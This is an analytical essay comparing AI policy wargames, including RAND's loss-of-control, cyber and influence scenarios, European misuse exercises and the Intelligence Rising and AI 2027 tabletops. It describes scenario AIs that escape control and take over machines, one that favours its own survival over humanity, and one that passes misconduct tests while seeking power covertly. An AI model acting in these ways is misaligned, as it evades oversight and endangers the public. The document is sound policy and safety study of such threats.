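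The same difficulty affects the back channel to China, which players hoped to set up before a crisis so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) supports their view that neither country could manage such dangers alone. It cites a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement shows that the two governments can settle a narrow question about AI in calm conditions, but opening their networks to each other during an attack would be much harder.

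Nobody played China, so the game can't show whether Beijing would answer. Chinese officials would face their own attribution problem. They would have to decide whether the agents were really out of control or were an American weapon, and Washington would be asking them to trust its account. In Proud Prophet, the two sides used a hotline at every step but didn't believe each other. A hotline for AI emergencies would probably also need a way to exchange evidence, such as samples of the agents' code.

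American players didn't fully trust China either. They worried that it or another state might take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter this. The committee could therefore end up asking Beijing for help while moving forces to deter it.

### What to ask of civilians

Two of the four groups discussed the public at length. In turn 1, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would hinder their response. In turn 2, they considered what people might do on their own initiative after hearing that uncontrolled AI agents were taking over machines.

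Some players thought the threat was serious enough to justify a form of civil defence in which ordinary people might destroy machines that could harm them. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. The two groups did not reach agreement, but both wanted a playbook for public messaging.

Such a playbook is hard to write while the disagreement remains, because people will mainly want to know what they should do. The objection to vigilantes seems the stronger argument, given what players had said about shutdowns. If the government can't tell which machines the agents control, vigilantes are unlikely to do better. Civilians may still be able to help with simpler tasks, such as unplugging a particular model of household robot after its manufacturer confirms that it is vulnerable.

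### A crisis that begins with an unclear report

Robot Insurgency begins with 26 deaths, so the players know there is an emergency. A crisis could also begin with a report that may be wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer's laboratory. Later injects added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. The American think tank held the simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University.

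Participants played US government bodies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They had to verify the intelligence before choosing a proportionate response, and they debated how to contain the system and what the law allowed. These questions come earlier in a crisis than most of those in Robot Insurgency. Officials who act on a false report may close a laboratory needlessly or provoke a rival, but if they dismiss a true report, they lose the period when the system is easiest to contain.

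One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place", neither a plan nor a manual, for any of these events. He also thought it seemed impossible to write a single plan for them all. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that current crisis response models may not suit the speed and ambiguity of threats from AI.

This evidence is thin because the organisers presented their own research on AI risks before play began, and their account lists what the teams argued about but not what they decided. Still, the simulation led Huang to ask for a plan even though it didn't open with a catastrophe, which makes it a little harder to attribute the same demand in Robot Insurgency to the death toll alone.

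Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who hosted the simulation with Jennifer Tang, later co-wrote *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which is about "indications and warning", the intelligence term for signs that a threat is developing. An agreed list of such signs could help with the decision officials faced at the start of the simulation, which was whether an ambiguous report deserved their attention.

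### Other scenarios, and players from business

RAND has since studied loss of control by combining players' observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games covered five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one for Europe and one for the Korean Peninsula. RAND describes the problem as getting through a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". This is broader than the problem in Robot Insurgency, where technical control fails first and players treat the economy and public trust mainly as things their response might damage.

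RAND's report on economic and societal impacts covers another set of 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. It combines Business and Civil Society with a scenario called Economic Crisis. The players included business and civil society leaders as well as former officials, AI policy experts and researchers, from the United States, Europe and Asia.

These players, like those in Robot Insurgency, worried about how much a government depends on AI companies. In Robot Insurgency, the companies had expertise that the government urgently needed. In the economic games, however, players repeatedly worried that a few frontier developers could become powerful enough to resist oversight and rival governments. RAND therefore recommended that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves, without relying on what the developers report. It also recommended a playbook for dealing with dominant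 companies, with measures ranging from sharing information to emergency intervention.

A government may need both approaches with the same company. If a developer's agent has escaped and only the developer's engineers understand it, officials need those engineers at once, but they also need someone independent to check the company's account of what went wrong. The rapid analysis team that Robot Insurgency players asked for would be more useful if it could also check that account.

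Players in RAND's Societal Warfare games, in which China exploits American unrest over AI, also struggled to identify the source of the campaign in time to respond. In the economic games, players found no easy way to compete with China while limiting unrest at home. They saw that adopting AI faster to keep up could worsen the unrest, while slowing down could cause the United States to lose its economic and geopolitical position.

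The remedies also differed. Players in nearly every economic game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could cope. RAND proposed that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency spending in advance, to begin once job losses pass a set threshold. The shutdown playbook in Robot Insurgency rests on a similar idea of making the difficult decisions before the emergency. But governments know how to collect the statistics for an economic threshold, whereas there is no agreed measure of how far out of control an AI agent is.

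In RAND's Business and Civil Society report, which was out by April 2026, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders. Officials in Robot Insurgency could only ask whether companies would switch off their robots, whereas a player heading a robot company can order the shutdown. That player has to weigh the decision against lawsuits and the customers who depend on the machines.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, explain why such roles matter. Private firms do most frontier research, technology is moving faster than regulation, and many of AI's effects occur in places that the state doesn't directly control. They argue that business and civil society can fill some of the gaps in government action. Their case draws on interviews and a literature review as well as five RAND tabletop exercises.

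The effect of the players themselves is harder to judge. The economic games differed from Robot Insurgency in both subject and players, and either difference could explain why their players worried more about corporate power. Former officials may also play chief executives badly, a problem Avin and colleagues found when players had little idea of what the head of an AI laboratory can do. Running Robot Insurgency with a group of executives, and changing nothing else, would allow a direct comparison.

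The reports probably count some of the same games. Business and Civil Society belongs to both sets of 26, and RAND's report on 17 European games covers months in which the European Energy games also took place. Agreement between the reports is therefore not always independent confirmation.

### Does the scenario create the demand?

A sceptic could object that RAND designed the game to produce the answer it got. Its designers told players that uncontrolled agents had spread around the world, then asked what the country lacked. Players would naturally ask for better defences and new plans, and they did not have to pay for any of it. Donors to the work included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded research on AI risk, although RAND states that donors do not influence its findings.

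Smith and colleagues at RAND argue that the effects of AGI are too large and uncertain for the government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they use the games to learn beforehand what people in a crisis would try to find out and what they would wish they had. The researchers chose loss of control because people often describe its potential harm as very large, although the researchers accept that it is unclear how it would come about. Girven asks more broadly whether human institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build.

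This answer works well against the objection that the scenario is extreme. A fire service can check whether its ladders reach the top floor of a tower block without proving that the block will burn. The answer is weaker when a result follows from the scenario itself. Many players thought that an effective response to the rogue agent might be nearly impossible because it had spread so far, but the designers had decided how far it would spread. The players' reaction therefore reflects the design of turn 2 and provides very little evidence of how hard it would be to contain a real agent.

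Some requests depend more on the scale of the disaster than others. Even if an agent had spread to only a dozen servers, officials would want to trace it, find out whether its behaviour was an accident and reach the right person at the company. They would have far less use in that case for electromagnetic-pulse weapons or a national backup for the food system. Even the more modest requests don't yet justify spending money, because a game in which everything is free can't show what players would give up to get them.

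Work outside the games gives some support to the claim that plans are missing. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also called for comprehensive emergency protocols, though they too published through RAND. Gruetzemacher (2026), who had worked with Avin on role-play, found extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once it has happened. His proposed framework covers containing and neutralising the system, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand it. This gap in the published literature makes the players' complaint more credible, though governments may have plans they haven't published.

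RAND could test the objection by running the game with a smaller threat and a limited budget. The attack would kill nobody, the agent would be running in three data centres, and players would have enough money for only two of the capabilities on their list. If they still chose rapid analysis of AI models, the size of the original disaster would be a poor explanation for why players asked for it.

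## Government games about rival states, misuse and unrest

Robot Insurgency is one of several crisis games RAND has run with the same fictional Principals Committee. In the others, the crisis starts with a rival government, an accident or public anger about AI, but the players' roles are the same. Comparing these games and the European exercises is a rough way to find out how much the type of crisis affects players' willingness to use force.

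### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots begins with reports from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI.

Predd and colleagues summarise six runs. In their version, the committee learns of the Chinese programme through intelligence, whereas in Girven's account China announces it. The difference would matter to a real committee, because a public announcement could be a bluff aimed at Washington, while an intelligence report may be wrong, and acting on it could reveal how the agencies got the information.

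Players had to judge a technical claim in each turn. A decision to spend $200 billion doesn't show that the money will produce AGI in a year, and a company that wants government help has an obvious reason to claim success. Players wanted the government to be able to track frontier AI at home and abroad. They also wanted a framework for dealing with developers that would allow closer collaboration as the technology became more powerful.

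Much of the discussion was about how to help American companies go faster. Players debated what was holding the companies back and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered opening proprietary, sensitive or even classified data to AI laboratories. That would be a large step, because a model trained on classified data would itself become secret and worth stealing.

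Players disagreed mainly about how much it matters who gets AGI first. Some thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. They were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable, and they wanted the government to bypass its usual procedures to act in time.

How much time players thought they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. A player who meant a system that does office work as well as a person would see time for months of review by government departments, while a player who meant a system that can design its own successor would fear that China's lead would be permanent before the review was over. The two could agree on every fact in the intelligence report and still recommend opposite things.

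Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an *entente*, a limited understanding between rivals. An entente requires a greater sacrifice in the second turn, because the United States may by then have a lead to give up.

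### Cyber Surprise

In the game Cyber Surprise, China already has the advantage. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a March 2026 newsletter article, describes RAND's report on six sessions of the game held in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, they learn that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that analyses and writes software and repairs its weaknesses. American spies have long had access to Chinese networks, but they are losing it as LING MAO fixes the security flaws.

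Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip factories and communications. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI system may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* probably includes Cyber Surprise because of the second possibility.

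Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures. They wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify risking retaliation.

At first, they were alarmed by a defensive measure. China was repairing its own networks, which any government would want to do, and the United States was losing its ability to break into them. Scholars of international relations call it a *security dilemma* when one state's effort to protect itself makes another feel less safe. An American programme to patch every water plant and power station with AI might look just as threatening to China.

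The risk of losing access can change the committee's decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the committee sees a 50 per cent chance that LING MAO gives China a dangerous advantage. Sabotage would prevent 10 units of harm if the danger is real and none if it isn't, and retaliation would cause 4 units of harm either way. Sabotage today is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 unit. If the committee waits for conclusive evidence, it will attack only if the danger is real, for a gain of 6 units. If access is sure to last, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 units, and the committee should wait. If the chance of still having access by then is only 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units, and sabotage today looks better even though the evidence against China is no stronger.

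Retaliation matters just as much in this calculation. If it causes a loss of 5 units or more, sabotage today gains nothing, however fast the window closes. But the game has no Chinese team, so players never face a real reply. If RAND wrote the second turn in advance, as it did in Robot Insurgency, a group that chose sabotage could interpret the attacks on American banks as retaliation, while a group that held back would see them as unprovoked.

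Players had to estimate the danger without reliable intelligence about LING MAO and without knowing how far comparable American models had progressed. The second gap should be much easier to close, since the government can reach the American companies that build the models. Players also asked for playbooks on protecting infrastructure, handling economic disruption and coordinating with allies.

The evidence that the players were aggressive is fairly weak. The newsletter's author calls their willingness to escalate "striking" but reports only that "many" or "several" players took a given position, so it is unclear whether most of a group did. A commentator is also likely to pick out the most dramatic part of a long report.

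### Viral Uplift

In Viral Uplift, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran ten exercises with 119 players in total, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

The players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI was a "force multiplier" that mainly helps people who are already dangerous, or a "game changer" that makes many more people dangerous. In the first case, a government can concentrate on watching those people. In the second, there will be too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. Players disagreed about which approach was more fruitful, and about how much of the models' legitimate use in science and business to give up for security.

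They were also unsure about thresholds for deterrence and conflict escalation. Deterrence means threatening consequences severe enough to put an opponent off, so it can't prevent an accidental release. It might still discourage a government from acquiring or using such a weapon. To make that threat, the committee would have to decide how much evidence it needs and which act would trigger a response. If it set the threshold too low, a laboratory accident could become a reason for war.

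Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning helps against both accidents and attacks, so players could agree on it without deciding whom to blame or how dangerous AI had become.

According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report by Shenk and colleagues, players also thought that advanced AI capabilities probably could not be contained. They preferred to build resilience, for example through medical countermeasures and partnerships with companies. The plot may have encouraged their pessimism, since the virus is already out and others are already copying the idea.

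### Societal Warfare

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about AI safety. The campaign then turns into physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

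Players struggled to work out who was responsible because the events were so different. A protest outside a data centre is lawful, and the government should protect it. A foreign agency may have promoted it online, and somebody may set fire to the building that night. The arsonist could be a Chinese agent or a local electrician who lost his job. Police, intelligence agencies and the military would each have grounds to take the case, and a heavy response to the wrong person would confirm what the protesters already thought of their government.

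According to RAND, players concluded that the Chinese messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI firms, not because the messages were convincing. This is only the players' opinion, since none of them represented the public. If they are right, revealing that China is behind a message won't help much when the grievance in it is real. RAND therefore treats public trust as a matter of national security and recommends retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from AI firms.

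In the short term, ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses seemed inadequate. RAND recommends a clear strategy for escalation and "asymmetric" options, which differ in kind from the attack. It also recommends that the United States and its allies investigate such campaigns jointly. A joint accusation would be harder for China to dismiss as American propaganda, though several governments may need longer to agree on one.

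State and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, without clear communication with Washington or enough understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND presents this as a critical gap. But all the players sat on a federal committee, so the game shows only that people in federal roles expected the problem. A game with a governor's team in a second room, receiving the first reports of a fire, could show what actually goes wrong.

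### Misuse of a national champion in Europe

RAND Europe developed the exercises for Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises involved a company that the players' own government had backed and funded. Criminals were using the company's model, which Shamir and colleagues called FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials played the cabinet and had to respond.

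Players in the FlowGPT scenario spent part of their time debating whether they were in a crisis. The deaths in Robot Insurgency make the crisis obvious, but FlowGPT made a familiar crime faster and more common, and a gradual rise has no obvious point at which it becomes a national emergency. For example, a country's hospitals might usually report 20 cyberattacks a month and then report 60. The police could still treat each attack as a separate crime, although the total may be more than the hospitals can handle.

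The officials also lacked facts that might have settled the argument. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't say which systems to protect first. They had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT themselves and relied on whatever the developer volunteered about its risks. Moving against the developer also meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging an asset the state had paid for, which probably gave some officials a reason to hope the problem was routine.

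The outcome of this dispute about incident escalation would decide who took charge and which powers they could use. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments should agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis. A threshold of 50 attacks a month would greatly reduce argument in cabinet, but only if someone was keeping count.

In the second turn, the criminals could also use an open-weight model that was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or add a safeguard for all users overnight, and a government that funds the developer can press it to do so. None of these measures works on copies that people have downloaded to their own machines. If the cabinet had used the first turn to force FlowGPT's developer to restrict its product, it had already taken the political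 damage, and the criminals could still switch to the open-weight model.

The officials' remaining options were mainly defensive. Their proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to staging mock attacks on important systems. They found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. They also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations.

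Officials debated whether to share information about the threat only within small groups of trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Wider sharing lets more potential victims protect themselves, but more potential attackers learn what works. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so officials wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. Shamir and colleagues point to public funding and procurement as leverage for getting information from developers. That could work on a company like the one behind FlowGPT, but is unlikely to work on a foreign company that gives its model away.

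### A workshop in Canada

CIGI held a scenarios workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered possible futures rather than responding to an unfolding crisis. The organisers created five scenarios for 2030 by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are near the frontier. In one, AI progress has stalled, and in another, an advanced but still limited AI leaves society vulnerable. In the other three, *superintelligence* (AI far beyond human ability) is controlled by competing powers, by a single power or by nobody.

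Covering five futures in a day helps people notice that a policy suited to one may be useless in another. For a future in which AI progress stalls, for instance, CIGI suggests that governments promote AI adoption and strengthen cyberdefences. Those measures would do little about a superintelligence that nobody controls.

Most of the recommendations favour cooperation, including arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers. In one, CIGI accepts that states may sabotage each other's AI projects and proposes protocols to make sabotage and retaliation "scaled and predictable". It cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argue that states should deter any bid for sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage it. Cyber Surprise players wanted to do something similar, but they were considering sabotage in a hurry, with no agreed limits and no idea how Beijing would interpret it.

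### Force, secrecy and cooperation

The games put their players under different kinds of pressure:

| Game | What players faced | Main source of pressure | What players favoured or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI | A 12-month deadline | Split between countering China and an entente |
| Cyber Surprise | A Chinese cyber AI, then attacks of uncertain origin | Disappearing access to Chinese networks | Many for sabotage or using the remaining access |
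| Viral Uplift | A pandemic and a race for similar weapons | Harm already spreading | Early warning, with disputes over deterrence |
| Societal Warfare | A Chinese influence campaign, then physical attacks | Unrest moving faster than investigators | Quicker attribution and less conventional responses |
| European exercises | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model, then an open-weight rival | More attacks, with no agreed crisis threshold | Better defences and ways to work with allies |

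Players were most inclined to use force when they thought a rival's advantage would last and they were running out of time to prevent it. Cyber Surprise met both conditions. In Two Moonshots, players had up to a year to act, and they disagreed about whether the advantage would last. Those who thought it would last wanted a more aggressive response.

Uncertainty about the culprit didn't reliably restrain players. In both Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, players were unsure who was responsible, but they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggression. Players who are unsure can wait safely only if delay does little harm, and both scenarios made delay dangerous.

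Governments had a reason to keep secrets when using what they knew would give something away. American access to Chinese networks is valuable only while China is unaware of it. A president who called Beijing to ask about LING MAO might reveal how he had heard of it, so the best source of information also made it harder to talk to China. The European debate over sharing threat intelligence involved a milder version of the same problem.

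Players recommended cooperation more readily when the threat didn't come from a rival state. The European officials faced criminals, and players in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help against a rogue agent. The players in Two Moonshots who favoured an entente still faced a rival state, but they saw unsafe AI as a danger to both countries.

### Scenario, role or nationality

Robot Insurgency provides the best evidence that the scenario affects players' choices. Smith and colleagues found that the same people in the same roles wanted to confront China or work with it, depending on who the culprit was. Two Moonshots shows that the scenario explains only part of such choices, because its players had the same facts and still split between confrontation and entente according to their beliefs about AGI.

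Comparisons between games are less reliable because different people played them. Some Cyber Surprise sessions included former national security officials, and Societal Warfare included law students. If Cyber Surprise groups were more aggressive, the closing window may explain it, or the former officials may have been more willing to use tools they once controlled. These four American scenarios also account for just 29 of the hundreds of games at RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, and the others may look different.

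The effect of roles cannot be isolated because RAND used the same committee in all four American scenarios. Its members are responsible for protecting the United States, and the National Security Advisor has convened them to recommend something to the President. Recommending no action would be awkward in such a meeting, even when it is the best policy. RAND's business and civil society games changed the scenario as well as the roles, so they don't isolate the effect either.

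An exercise with elected politicians doesn't settle the matter either. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, took members of two House committees through a simulated Taiwan crisis, described in its *Red Kraken*. The members weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). One of the committees exists to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party. If its members took a hard line, that could reflect their role as legislators, the scenario or the views they already held when they joined the committee.

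The European officials had no hostile state to attack. Their opponents were criminals, and the company behind the misused model was their own. Their preference for coordination therefore doesn't show that Europeans are less inclined than Americans to use force. The three European exercises raised the same main issues, which suggests that the results don't depend on one country's habits. But this agreement can't show how Americans would have handled FlowGPT or what a German cabinet would do about LING MAO. The Canadian workshop leaned towards cooperation, but CIGI hosted it through an initiative to advance international governance of AI.

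RAND's economic games drew on players from several continents, but *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* pools their views, so readers cannot tell whether players from Asia feared losing ground to China as much as Americans did. Even separate results would need careful interpretation, since a European playing an American secretary of defence may act as he imagines an American would.

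The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development. RAND had already begun playing a closely related game called Breakwater, introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). It is about when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. Its designers also ask how players' beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they will take. Disagreement about that speed divided the committee in Two Moonshots.

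## Games in which governments and AI companies race

In Two Moonshots, an American company claims to have built AGI, but nobody plays the company or knows what it did to reach that point. Other games begin years before such a claim and let the players determine whether anyone makes one. The best documented of these is Intelligence Rising, which grew out of the early role-play by Avin and colleagues. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists five versions of the game for different audiences, including an online role-play game and an educational board game.

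### How Intelligence Rising works

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments. The other two play an American company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's, and the facilitator works out the results of all the moves at once.

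Each team can take up to two policy actions a turn. Players can try anything they think of, such as signing a treaty, blockading Taiwan or bribing a rival's engineers. The team also decides how to use its research capacity, which stands for researchers, data and computing power. A "technology tree" shows which earlier advances each new one depends on. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to *radically transformative AI* (RTAI), the designers' term for AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

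A company can't use the same capacity for both safety research and advancing up the technology tree. New applications cause harms, which the game calls "concerns", and someone has to deal with them. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, as well as global stability.

A team can keep a policy action or research project secret, and the facilitator then resolves it in private. Dice rolls determine many uncertain outcomes, including whether a cyberattack succeeds and who wins the American presidential election, which is held every second turn. In the version that Avin and colleagues described, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it had put into a project.

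A team can win by gaining a decisive lead in one kind of power, but most games run until a team is ready to deploy RTAI. The facilitator then usually asks whether the team wants to hold back. If it deploys, a die roll determines whether the system is safe. Several teams may deploy in the final turn, each with its own roll, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad outcome for everyone.

The last rule makes a race dangerous even if no company cuts corners. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and that the rolls are independent. With one system, the chance of a good ending is 80 per cent. With two it is 64 per cent (0.8²), and with three it is 51 per cent. If haste reduces each system's chance of being safe to 60 per cent, the chance of a good ending with two systems is only 36 per cent.

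One online game that Gruetzemacher facilitated shows how the rules work together. The American team spent six years of game time on an agreement to stop most research into more capable AI and concentrate on safety. The agreement had no arbiter, and companies that none of the players controlled continued their research. China signed it while secretly building up its cyber power. When China's lead meant it might win the game, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet breaking the agreement to research cyberweapons. Alphabet instead tried to build human-level AI. China attacked the company's headquarters and servers, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but a Chinese-led coalition still won.

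This crisis has a plausible political cause: a government let its own company cheat and had no control over how far the cheating went. The player running Alphabet had meant to do the research in secret but misunderstood how secret actions worked, so a count of companies that openly broke agreements would include his mistake.

### What three facilitators learned from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Their evidence is what the three senior facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, had learned from running the games, rather than counts of events from recorded games. Each had run between 15 and 20 games, some jointly.

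Alexander Saeri, the only author who wasn't a facilitator, led the exercise. He gave each facilitator the forms they had filled in after games. The three facilitators then separately answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies recur, and how their own views had changed. In a final session, they grouped their answers and discussed them.

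The facilitators had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest they relied on memory, sometimes helped by a report they had written for a client. When they write that something happened "in most games", they are giving an experienced person's impression, and people may remember a nuclear war better than a treaty. The three facilitators were also not independent observers, since they had been swapping lessons for years and had designed the game, run it and written the study. They acknowledge these limits.

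If the companies publish their research, they almost always race each other. In most games the states join in by funding their companies or buying from them, and in a large minority the states race directly. Company teams spend a good deal of time telling governments how important safety is, but they put most of their research into capabilities and turn to safety only when radically transformative AI (RTAI) is close. No team in any of the games delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns.

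That last result is the most striking in the study because many of the players were already worried about AI. Some teams paused earlier, before anyone had AGI, and those games often ended better. One reason teams were less willing to pause later may be that a team close to deployment can convince itself that its rival is close too. If it also believes the rival's system is less safe than its own, it has a reason to deploy first even if it cares only about safety.

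In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching RTAI. Running the games made the facilitators more worried about such attacks. They think a state could see a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already guaranteed its independence.

**Agreements.** Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to comply or cheat. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. How easily it could cheat depended on how much effort had gone into verification. Verification is hard to arrange in the final turn. The facilitators saw better prospects when the states had recognised the danger early and built trust over years. Even then, the ending normally depended on a die roll.

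**Cyber theft.** Stealing a rival's algorithms or its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, was one of the most common events in the games. Early theft helped a team's research somewhat, but late theft could change the outcome of the race, particularly when one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power, which happened surprisingly often. A company could lead for eight years of game time and find in the last few minutes of play that its rival had stolen everything it had built. Pooling cyberdefences with an allied government helped, but an attacker could still succeed with a lucky roll.

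American company teams deceived their government much more often than Chinese ones did. The American teams tended to want something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation, and some agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for resources. Late in the game, the US government often partnered with a company and protected it, while the company decided whether to deploy RTAI. Chinese teams sat at one table and planned their moves together, almost as a single player, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams.

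The games are better evidence of what the players believed about China than of how China works. Of the 43 games, 35 had a physical location, none of them in China, and most participants were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. The facilitators observed that people playing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those playing the American government, and that those playing companies were the least responsible.

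**Sudden crises.** In about a third of the more recent games, the shortage of computing power led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories. This slowed AI development but did not stop it, and it left the world less stable. A change of US president from a Democrat to a Republican could wreck agreements that had taken several turns to negotiate. The damage depended on how players imagined the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing one party's president to the other's. World stability typically fell from seven out of ten at the start to two or three by the fourth turn. Fighting never improved an ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush.

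Another limitation is that only large companies have teams. A start-up can appear only as a shock that the facilitator introduces, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups had been producing the most innovative AI. The players also came to the game mainly by word of mouth. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned with AI risk, and at least 39 included some players with expert knowledge of AI. These players make better-informed moves than the general public would, but they may share the designers' view of where AI is heading.

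### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, players compete to develop an AI that may turn out to be faulty. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which somebody plays the AI. The exercise is based on the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027.

The announcement of an *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise* in Munich quotes the starting position from the organisers' website. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for a session at a community space, gives the other basic rules. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and the whole session takes three to four hours. The facilitator,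 known as "Reality", plays every role that no player has taken and rolls dice when the result of an action is truly uncertain.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen people in which Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI. He sat opposite the players acting as the US President and his chief of staff, and next to a man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler first rolled dice to set the AI's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. The roll gave him an AI that wasn't malicious but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The AI became more capable each round, at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

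Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans would be worse than a real one's. This could make the exercise too reassuring. It could also make it too alarming, because someone playing a rogue AI will probably want to do something dramatic. When the AI tries something no human could do, such as persuading a president to do almost anything, the facilitator has to guess whether it works.

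Even so, an AI player changes what the other players must consider. Players of Robot Insurgency asked for a psychological analysis of agents that would never answer. In these games, players can negotiate with the AI, be deceived by it or come to depend on its advice. In one game, the American laboratories tested their model for blatant misconduct, and it passed because it was seeking power by less obvious means. A scripted agent could pass or fail such a test, but it couldn't adapt to whatever test the players devised.

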